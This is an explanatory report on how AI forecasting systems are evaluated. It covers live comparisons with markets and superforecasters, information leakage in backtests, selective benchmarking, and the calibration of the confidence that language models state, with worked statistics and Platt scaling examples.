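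In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters had predicted the Federal Reserve's decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment and Harford, a columnist at the newspaper, both report that the AI system matched the market but did not beat it. The system may have matched the market because it based its forecasts on market prices. According to the explanation it produced before the April 2026 meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

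The AI half of this test was also a backtest, though the newspaper accounted for the model's training cutoff.

Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* cites an earlier *Financial Times* analysis that found the superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures prices on the Fed's rate decisions in 2024 and 2025. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was for a time below 90%.

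A correct forecast of 100% scores only slightly better than a correct forecast of 92%. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score was 0.006 and the superforecasters' was zero. Had the Fed not cut, the market would have scored 0.85 and the superforecasters 1. Going from 92% to 100% improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 96%, and because the Fed meets eight times a year, it would take decades of such decisions to tell a true 96% from a true 92%. The superforecasters' record over several years is encouraging, but this one success is weak evidence that they, or any machine that imitated them, should forecast 100%.

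### Trading profits

Systems that consistently beat a market should make money, and some developers say theirs do. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another reported beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. Astral Codex Ten believes them but offers no evidence beyond their own statements.

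If the Kalshi story is accurate, any one trader would be unlikely to get that result by luck. When prices are fair, a trader who starts with $35 and adds no money has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching $2 million, whatever the betting strategy. But a great many people bet on Kalshi, and we are less likely to hear from those who lost their $35. The stock-market claim is weaker, because a fund could easily gain a 25% lead over a short period by luck.

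An AI system can also profit without better forecasts of hard questions. It can watch hundreds of small markets and bet within seconds of a news report, before anyone else has corrected the price. The Kalshi founder said he couldn't do it again because the easy money was limited, his system had already taken it, and others with similar systems were now competing for what was left. This suggests that the gains came from prices few people were watching, which is consistent with the Federal Reserve test, where many people were watching and the AI system had no edge.

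Preseen, the company behind the Kalshi claim, has also done well in contests scored by others. Its bots were among the ten that nearly matched the Pros in spring, and one beat every human in a Metaculus contest on financial questions. This record makes the Kalshi claim more believable than it would be from an unknown firm. Outsiders could tell whether the system was forecasting better than the market or only reacting faster if they had a complete list of its bets, including those from losing accounts, with the time, price and stake of each.

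## Tests on questions already resolved: leakage and selective benchmarks

Live tests are slow, and small differences in accuracy take many questions to detect. Suppose two forecasters' squared errors on the same question typically differ by 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.01 in their average Brier scores would take about 400 questions, and detecting a difference of 0.003 would take more than 4,000. A developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a system this week can't wait for that many outcomes, so researchers usually run a backtest on questions already resolved, which they can score at once.

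A score on resolved questions measures forecasting skill only if no information from after the forecast date reaches the system. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways such information can leak.

### How outcomes reach the forecaster

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for most language models, the date at which the training data supposedly end. It is meant to warn users about stale answers, and it may cover only the first stage of training. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 by asking when Biden had met Xi that year. The first answer was that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This might have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.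 A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, but using it leaves fewer questions to test on.

Search engines can also leak later information. Publishers often update a page without changing its date, so a search restricted to old pages can return new information. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter searched for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. Even pages that really are old can give hints, because today's search engine ranks them by what later turned out to matter. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

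A question can also give away its own answer. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a researcher can grade the question in 2025, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier benchmark and 10% in another had this flaw. Researchers can avoid it by using only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the time of grading.

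Programs that write questions from old news articles create a similar problem. One such question, from a forecasting benchmark, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that unless it had happened. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions from that benchmark.

Economists face this problem when they use language models to read central-bank statements. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) points out that a model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring it from a 2021 Federal Reserve statement. Comparing forecasts made with and without the model can't settle how much it has memorized, because economic series have too few observations.

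### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leakage can be prevented by instructing a model to use only information from before a certain date. The test used nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, some resolved before every model's cutoff and the others after every cutoff. People found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones.

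Li and colleagues then told the models not to use any information from after 1 January 2023. This closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between old and new questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Elections and wars get far more coverage, so their outcomes probably appear many more times in the training data.

Reading the models' explanations doesn't reveal the problem. When Li and colleagues asked for written reasoning, 98.8% of the explanations from models trained to reason at length didn't mention later events. These models still did better on the old questions by 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models.

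Li and colleagues recommend abandoning backtests on events from before a model's training cutoff. Part of their evidence comes from questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, just before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and just after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), though they did about equally well on later questions. But DeepSeek's training data also covered the months leading up to the outcomes, which would have helped even if the data never mentioned the outcomes. A backtest set in January 2023 should exclude both the outcomes and any other information from after that date, though only the outcomes would give the model the answers.

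### How much a little leakage helps

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that this ambiguity undermines the standard check for leakage, which compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have seen the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, because their background knowledge was more up to date for those questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

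They also work out how much partial leakage would help if it pulls a forecast some fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

If a model without leaked information would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens, its squared error is 0.36. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

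One study measured the effect of leakage directly by training two copies of an open model on the same text, except that one copy's news-style documents stated how certain questions had turned out. A single document about a question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the score improved by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and by 0.010 on the easiest fifth, so leakage makes a backtest most misleading on the hardest questions.

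Zhang and Stadie argue that researchers can keep using backtests if they have a clean reference, such as live forecasts from an older model in the same family. Using this method, they found that GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests leakage before that date. They found no significant leakage in five other models that had failed the standard check. But most of these tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11. They can catch a badly contaminated score, but they are too imprecise to check the best-known claims that AI equals human forecasters, which depend on differences of 0.002 and 0.003.

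### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine in September 2024. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that it was right 87.7% of the time on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. The margin of error on the bot's figure was 1.4 points, twice its lead over the crowd.

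The bot's Brier score was 0.0934 and the crowd's was 0.0952. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* points out that the bot beat the crowd only after an adjustment that the crowd's forecasts did not get. FutureSearch builds forecasting systems and declares this as a conflict of interest, but the scores support its point, since the bot scored 0.0999 without the adjustment, which is worse than the crowd.

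The adjustment, called Platt scaling, recalibrates forecasts. Its simplest version multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of √3, a forecast of 70% becomes 81% and one of 30% becomes 19%. This helps when forecasts are too cautious, as averages of many people's forecasts often are, so it might have improved the crowd's forecasts too.

The researcher Danny Halawi then ran the bot's published code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, so the bot's error was 38% larger. He also found that GPT-4o, the model inside the bot, had information about Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House in late October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question. The failed replication shows that the bot's performance didn't carry over to other questions. It doesn't prove that leakage produced the original result, since the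 new questions may have suited the bot less for other reasons.

Another test is whether the bot's forecasts are consistent with each other. This can be checked without knowing any outcomes, so leakage can't affect it. A LessWrong user asked the bot for the chance that Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030 and before 2040, and it gave 35% and 30%. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because if Iran possesses a weapon before 2030, it has also possessed one before 2040.

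Some claims that models match human forecasters have been weak for reasons unrelated to leakage. FutureSearch describes another 2024 study, with 31 questions, that counted forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored about 0.19, so by that standard it was equivalent to someone who always said 50%, which scores 0.25. Results also depend on which humans the models are compared with. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that leading models seemed to beat the crowd on 464 Metaculus questions but did significantly worse than a group of experts.

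### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from the hedge fund Bridgewater, makes a more careful claim. It describes a system in which ten agents research a question independently, a supervisor program looks up facts they disagree on, and Platt scaling makes the resulting forecast more extreme. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.1076 and superforecasters scored 0.1110, a difference that was not statistically significant.

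This system also needed Platt scaling to beat the superforecasters, since the unscaled versions scored between 0.1125 and 0.1140. But when Alur and colleagues applied the same adjustment to the superforecasters' predictions, their system still did better, even with the constant that gave the superforecasters their best score.

They estimate that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. But each forecast draws on many results. If each forecast used 50 and leaks were independent, more than half of the forecasts would include at least one leak. They used a language model to flag leaks, and it missed 9 of 25 leaks in a sample they checked by hand.

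Their robustness checks are more reassuring. Removing every flagged response changed the score of a simpler version of the system only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Setting the forecast to 50% on every question with five or more flags raised the score to 0.1166. These checks can't correct for leaks the model missed or leakage through training data, and the system's lead was only 0.0034.

The live test covered 64 prediction markets that closed in August 2025. The system scored 0.1002 and the market price 0.1111, but with so few markets the difference could easily be chance. The test included no superforecasters, so it supports the claim that the system is good but not that it equals them. Live forecasts on ForecastBench have since led to a separate claim of parity, which Good Judgment disputes.

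The market price was more accurate than the system in a larger backtest of 1,610 questions, which came from 322 markets at five dates each. The price scored 0.111 and the system scored 0.126 (lower is better). An average that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, so the system still added information to the price.

### A baseline with no language model

Anyone can forecast a market question by copying the market price, and a question about a data series by looking up how often similar questions resolved yes. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used these two methods as a baseline on 400 questions from two ForecastBench rounds in autumn 2025. Murphy's system keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after each search.

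| System | Brier Index compared with the baseline | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy's system, all questions | +3.4 | Yes |
| Murphy's system, data series only | +4.5 | Yes |
| Murphy's system, markets only | +2.3 | No |
| xAI's Grok 4.20 (one round) | +1.4 | No |
| Lightning Rod Labs' Foresight-32B (one round) | −1.5 | No |

The fourth system in the comparison, from Cassi AI, was also not significantly better than the baseline. Only Murphy's system beat the baseline overall, and its clear advantage was on data series, where the baseline is a crude base rate. This fits Dominus's finding that no ForecastBench entry significantly beat the market after correction for the number of tests.

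The comparison with rival systems is not entirely fair. Murphy took the rivals' forecasts from the live leaderboard but ran the new system afterwards, with filters to keep out information from after the forecast dates. An audit found such information in 1.5% of the search results that passed the filters. The system also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training cutoff was before the forecast dates but which Google released after them. The comparison therefore does not meet the stricter standard of using only questions that resolved after a model's release.

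Murphy also tried the AIA Forecaster's way of combining forecasts and found it less accurate than a plain average, the opposite of what Alur and colleagues reported. The method that does best in one backtest may not do best in another, even when the questions come from the same source.

### Pretrained time-series models

Developers now train large models on vast collections of time series and use them to forecast new series without further fitting. This takes cross-learning much further than the M4 and M5 winners did, but it makes leakage harder to rule out. The training collection may include the test series or a related one. For example, a model trained on Danish electricity demand through 2024 has indirect information about Swedish demand in 2023, because the same cold spells affect both. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), notes that there are still no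 large audits of whether the standard test series were really new to these models.

On existing data, the pretrained models often do well. In *FETS Benchmark* (2026), which covers energy data, Chronos-2 had the lowest median error when it could use outside variables, beating even boosted trees that were tuned and trained on each series' full history. In *SynForecast* (2026), simple statistical methods had the lowest error in nine of ten comparisons on series from the M4 contest. These results don't conflict, because the neural networks in *SynForecast* were tiny, with fewer than 200,000 parameters, and had no calendar information to use, since the M4 series had artificial dates.

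An accurate central forecast doesn't guarantee good prediction intervals. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a comparison on six public datasets in which the calibration of five pretrained models got worse as they forecast further ahead.

Live benchmarks avoid the overlap problem. Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Impermanent*, have models forecast activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They count events such as new issues and code changes in 400 popular projects and divide each model's error by that of a forecast of zero activity. These are the median results up to 12 February 2026, where lower is better:

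| Model | Error of the central forecast | Error of the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 0.76 | 2.27 |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.79 | 2.34 |
| Same season's last value | 1.27 | 2.95 |
| Theta | 1.52 | 2.49 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 2.80 | 2.23 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 3.16 | 2.26 |

All four pretrained models had better central forecasts than the statistical methods. When the whole forecast distribution was scored, exponential smoothing and ARIMA had lower median errors than TiRex and Chronos-2, though the pretrained models had better average ranks. Every figure in the last column is above 1, so a forecast of zero activity would typically have scored better than any of these models. The results cover one unusual kind of data over a short period, and Garza and colleagues expect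 the rankings to change.

Another live benchmark, *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), shows how hard such results can be to compare. It scores each model only on forecasts issued after the model joined. On one series of wave measurements, three pretrained models had errors less than one-fortieth as large as the seasonal baseline's, while three others had errors about as large as the baseline's. The simplest explanation is that the models were scored on different weeks. A fair comparison would score the baseline on the same weeks as each model.

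The main test in the Nordic electricity study was not live, but the study also includes a log of forecasts made in advance. According to *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, a scheduled program issues each forecast while most of its 96 target hours are still in the future.

### Choosing the datasets

Selective reporting can make a method look better than it is, even when the data are clean. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment on this, *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024). In it, Roque, Soares and colleagues tested 13 forecasting methods, from exponential smoothing to neural networks, on 13 standard datasets. They then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best.

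Depending on which three datasets were chosen, seven of the 13 methods could come first and twelve could reach the top three. With four datasets, a typical number in published papers, six could come first and ten could reach the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but ten methods could still reach the top three.

The neural network Informer ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, but could come first on a selection of five datasets. Exponential smoothing had one of the two best median ranks and was more consistent than its closest rival, the neural network NHITS. None of the 13 methods was a large pretrained model, so the exact percentages may not apply to such models. The experiment shows that selective reporting can make a method look best, but it didn't measure how often researchers do this. There are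 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13, so it matters whether the developer chose them before seeing the results.

The choice of test period can mislead in the same way. Suppose an election is a coin toss, and each of 100 later events has a 90% chance if one candidate wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster gives every event 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A system that gives every event 90%, as if the first candidate were certain to win, has an expected score of 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 otherwise. The system is much worse on average, but it will beat the honest forecaster about half the time. More questions from the same year don't help, because they all depend on the same election. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own starting date.

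### When backtests have predicted live results

Some systems that did well in backtests have also done well in live forecasting. DeepMind's model improved hurricane track forecasts by a similar amount in both, and the AIA Forecaster did well on the 64 live markets where it was tested.

Google first tested its AI-written epidemic models on past COVID-19 seasons, where two problems could have inflated their scores. Later hospital figures can easily be withheld from a forecasting program, but the language model that writes the program may have trained on accounts of those same waves. It could then build the answer into the code, for example by assuming a peak in January. The system also writes many programs and keeps the ones that score best on past data, which favors lucky ones. Neither problem could inflate the live forecasts for 2025–26, which still matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles.

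Foresight-32B has a more mixed record. Its developers trained it on resolved questions and tested it on others they had held back. It scored 0.179 on the held-back questions, and a much larger general-purpose model scored 0.211. Foresight-32B later won a live contest on sports questions, but in Murphy's comparison, its live ForecastBench entry did no better than market prices and base rates.

These examples are also a biased sample, since people are more likely to cite a backtest if the system later succeeded. Developers who don't backtest have done well in live tournaments too, so a good live result doesn't show that the backtest helped.

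Some developers avoid waiting for outcomes by scoring forecasts against the crowd's current prediction. This prevents leakage of the outcome, but it rewards agreement with the crowd. In one experiment, a prompt tuned this way beat the original when scored against the crowd but did worse on about 350 live questions, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with the original's 4.71.

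## Experiments on the confidence AI systems report

If asked, an AI system will usually express its confidence in a forecast as a percentage, such as "90% sure", or a range, such as 4.5 to 5 million. In tests from 2025 and 2026, answers that a single model gave with 90% confidence were usually right only about 60% to 85% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Systems that average many forecasts can instead be underconfident, giving probabilities too close to 50%.

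### Where the number comes from

A stated confidence can come from four places:

- The model writes a number in its answer, just as it writes the rest of the text.
- The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the answer is a single token, such as A, B, C or D, its probability can serve as a confidence.
- Someone asks the same question ten times and counts how many answers agree.
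- Someone compares past confidence with past outcomes and adjusts new figures to match.

People using a chatbot normally see only the confidence figure it writes in its answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that this figure may reflect patterns in the training data, the wording of the question or the fluency of the preceding reasoning. The figure still matters because users and automated systems act on it.

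Developers can see token probabilities only if the provider releases them. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, needed the 20 most likely tokens for each answer, which they could get for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini but not for the models they tested from Anthropic and xAI. Token probabilities also become less useful when a model reasons before answering. After a page of reasoning that ends in favor of answer B, the model will probably put nearly all its probability on B, even if the reasoning was bad.

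Agreement among a model's repeated yes-or-no answers is a poor guide to the probability of an event. If an event has a 30% chance, a sensible model asked about it ten times might answer "no" every time. Metaculus avoids this problem in its own bots by prompting for a probability on each of their five runs.

Adjusting the figures requires a record of past forecasts. If a vendor has already adjusted its forecasts, a user who adjusts them again could overcorrect.

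### Ranges for numerical estimates

Epstein and colleagues tested small models, now outdated, on 500 questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (for the pennies, 10¹³). On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence made almost no difference, as GPT-4o-mini's results show:

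| Stated probability | Coverage of written ranges | Coverage of ranges from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, the researchers had the model answer with a single whole number, the power of ten, and recorded the probability it gave each candidate. If 6 had a probability of 50%, 7 had 30% and 5 had 15%, the 90% range would run from 5 to 7. These ranges contained the correct answer more often than the ranges the model wrote out, but at the 90% level their interval score was worse, so they were too wide for the extra coverage.

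Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it answers from only the middle of its probability distribution, leaving out the tails. If that middle part holds 65% of the probability, coverage will level off near 65% whatever confidence level the user asks for. But they devised this theory to explain the plateau, so the plateau can't count as a test of it. As a practical fix, they used a form of conformal prediction that widens the model's written ranges by an amount learned from similar questions. This brought coverage close to the stated levels.

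Larger and newer models do better, but their ranges are still too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about quantities, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage, and let them search a fixed collection of news articles. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. For each question, a model gave a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, which for a 90% range would normally be the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

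No model's ranges contained the correct answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 came last with 61.5%. The models missed two to four times as often as they should have. With 1,000 questions, chance could explain a shortfall of about two percentage points, but not Gemini's shortfall of about eleven.

Coverage was worse still when the prompt didn't name a probability, at 68% for GPT-5.4 and 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Chatbots often give ranges without a probability. When asked about Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million without being asked for one. These results suggest that such a range will contain the answer about two times in three.

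All the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further off. But most models' ranges contained more than 80% of the correct answers between 1 and 10, and less than 65% of those above 100,000.

A program wrote the questions from news articles, and flaws in the questions could have raised or lowered coverage. One sample question asks how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments had agreed on $300 billion in November 2024, so the answer could have been in a model's training data. But even a good range will miss if the program recorded the answer in the wrong units, which seems most likely with large numbers.

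### Probabilities for events and answers

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that closed after the models' training cutoffs. The models received only the question and its rules. Nel reports that GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had by far the worst calibration, with an average gap of 39.5 points between its stated probabilities and the outcomes. The gap for Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points.

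GPT-5.2's figure is almost certainly wrong. Each model had to answer yes or no and then give its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number of at least 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. It had evidently reported its confidence in whichever answer it gave, so Nel's calculation treated a confident, correct "no" as a confident, wrong "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2 had a similar mismatch, with 204 "no" answers and 257 numbers of at least 50%. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 had the same problem to a lesser degree.

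Nel also compared each model's confidence with whether its yes-or-no answer was right, which seems to avoid the problem:

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 64% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 65% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 66% | 32% |

All five models were overconfident, though by much less than the headline figures suggest. High confidence also had little justification, since always answering "no" would have got 60% of the questions right.

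Some results are better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and told them that a confidence of 25 out of 100 means a random guess among four options. Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence was close to its accuracy, with an average gap of about 6 points, compared with about 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated confidence had almost no relationship to whether the answer was right.

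*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the probabilities of a home win, draw or away win. However, it tested the average of seven models' probabilities, and averaging tends to pull extreme forecasts towards the middle, so individual models may still have been overconfident. The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. Among the forecasts in the lowest-rated group, the result to which the model gave the highest probability occurred 49.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% in the highest-rated group. The ratings were therefore useful for deciding which forecasts to trust more, though they weren't calibrated probabilities.

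The same was true, with a much larger error, when a model forecast its own success at mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimated its chance of resolving each one. The estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, but the model resolved only nine (10.3%). In a random pair of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the resolved one would have the higher estimate about 71% of the time. A mathematician could therefore use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve. Even the ranking is uncertain, because it is based on only nine successes, and the same argument resolved several of them, which were linked problems.

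### Longer reasoning

Nel concluded that extended reasoning harms calibration, but the main evidence was GPT-5.2's faulty score. Other tests had different results. Qin and Andriushchenko gave four models background information and varied how much they reasoned. Going from low to high effort raised the coverage of 90% ranges from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5, and by two or three points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1's coverage was highest at medium effort (78%) and lowest at high effort (76%).

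*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found the opposite with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had to judge how confident experts were in statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its overconfidence grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens, a few hundred words. On expert judgments about cancer hazards, it grew from 15.6% to 35.6%. The test measures agreement with experts' confidence, not how often the model's own forecasts come true, so it may be weak evidence about forecasting.

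*CALIBER* (2026) points out that reasoning also changes what a model's confidence refers to. Suppose a model solves a certain maths problem in six of every ten attempts. Before it starts, its confidence should be 60%. Once it has an answer, its confidence should refer to whether that particular answer is correct, so ideally it would be high after the six successes and low after the four failures. *CALIBER* trained models to report both numbers, each with its own target, and calibration improved on maths and question-answering tests.

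### Training models to report their confidence

Developers can also reward a model for accurate confidence during training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used a reward based on the Brier score. If the model states a confidence of p, it earns

2p − p², if the answer is right

−p², if the answer is wrong

Like the Brier score, this reward encourages honest reports of confidence, because on average it is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of being right. Correct answers also earn a higher reward, so the model does not benefit from giving bad answers with suitably low confidence. After training, most of the model's errors came with low confidence instead of high confidence, and its accuracy did not fall.

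This kind of training works by trial and error, so a model that nearly always writes "95%" will seldom try 60% and can't learn that 60% would have scored better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds an earlier stage in which the model makes several attempts at each question and learns to state confidence based on those attempts. This gives it a wider range of numbers to try, and it improved calibration on 16 benchmarks. However, these were academic tests of open-weight models, and a model trained to estimate how often it gets such questions right won't necessarily be able to estimate how predictable an election is.

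### Platt scaling

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can correct its numbers with Platt scaling. The simplest version multiplies the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by a constant b. The full version also adds a constant a:

new log-odds = b × old log-odds + a

It then converts the result back to a probability. The forecaster chooses the a and b that give the best score on past forecasts with known outcomes. A value of b below 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, while a value above 1 moves them away from 50%, which corrects hedging. The number a shifts every forecast towards yes or no.

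| Stated probability | b = 0.8, a = 0 | b = √3, a = 0 | b = 1, a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 66% | 81% | 59% |
| 95% | 91% | 99.4% | 92% |

The forecasts from the model that chose its own conjectures mainly needed to be shifted down. With b at 1 and a at −2.64, the correction subtracts 2.64 from the log-odds, so a stated 62% becomes about 10%. The AIA Forecaster's averaged forecasts were too cautious, so its developers set b to √3, which moves forecasts away from 50%.

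Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, which improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The larger gain is several times the 0.002 or 0.003 difference behind some claims that AI equals human forecasters. Platt scaling can correct forecasts that are too bold or too cautious, so a user has to look at the fitted b to find out which the bots had been.

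### Capping extreme forecasts

A simpler adjustment is to set limits, for example by changing anything above 99% to 99% and below 1% to 1%. This reduces the loss from a near-certain forecast that turns out wrong under the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses. If a bot gives 99.9% instead of 99% and is right, it gains 0.9 points. If it is wrong, it loses an extra 230. The higher figure improves the expected score only if the bot is wrong less than about once in 255 such forecasts, and bots make mundane mistakes more often than that. Some have misread an open question as already settled and submitted a near-certain forecast.

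Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* collected answers from 39 developers after the fall 2025 tournament. Among prizewinners, capping forecasts correlated with the bot's score at 0.48 (p = 0.005), the strongest correlation of any practice. About 47% of the top 15 capped their forecasts, compared with 29% of the lower half of the winners.

The association disappeared in the next survey, where Metaculus found a correlation of −0.03 among 41 bots in the spring 2026 tournament. This wasn't an exact repeat, because the spring calculation also included developers who won nothing. But the fall result was the largest of many correlations, so it was the most likely to have been inflated by chance. Capping is still an easy way to limit the damage from software errors, though there is little evidence that it makes a sound system more accurate. It also makes forecasts less useful to anyone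 who needs to tell a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 10,000, because both are reported as 1%.

### How many forecasts a confidence claim needs

If a system is right with probability p on each of n independent forecasts, its observed hit rate has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For 100 forecasts made with 95% confidence, the standard error of the hit rate is about 2.2 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated system would usually be right on 91 to 99 of them. Measuring the hit rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 forecasts.

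Claims of higher confidence take far more evidence to test because misses are rarer. If a system is wrong twice as often as its stated confidence implies, the last column below shows roughly how many forecasts a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting the problem, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a calibrated system.

| Stated confidence | Misses expected in 100 forecasts | Forecasts needed to detect twice as many misses |
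|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 80 |
| 95% | 5 | 170 |
| 99% | 1 | 900 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9,000 |

The same numbers apply to events given a 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1% chance. A system that is right only 99% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of making a hundred correct forecasts in a row, so such a run is weak evidence for a claim of 99.9%.

Large errors take far fewer forecasts to detect. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a probability of at least 90% to 20 of Nel's events, and 14 of them happened. Those forecasts averaged 94.6%, and if they had been calibrated, six or more misses would have occurred only about once in 2,000 such tests. But 20 forecasts are too few to show how large the error is, because the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. After such a test, a company could reasonably stop trusting a reported 95%, but it would need more data to know what probability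 to use instead.

### Whether calibration carries over

Good calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee it on another. Claude Opus 4.6 was well calibrated on the multiple-choice questions in *ConfidenceBench*, but its 90% ranges for quantities contained only 73.6% of outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was worse on the multiple-choice questions but had the best coverage of all 11 models on quantities. A buyer concerned mainly with calibration would have chosen the wrong model for one task by relying on the test of the other.

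Corrections to a system's confidence carry over only partly from one set of questions to another. Without Platt scaling, the AIA Forecaster's Brier score on one set of ForecastBench questions was 0.1140. Scaling fitted to questions from that same set improved the score to 0.1071, while scaling fitted to a different benchmark improved it to 0.1104, about half as much. The adjustment could also do harm. In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, bots whose developers made forecasts more extreme tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.30. That could be due to chance (p = 0.055), but pushing forecasts away from 50% should hurt a bot that is already overconfident.

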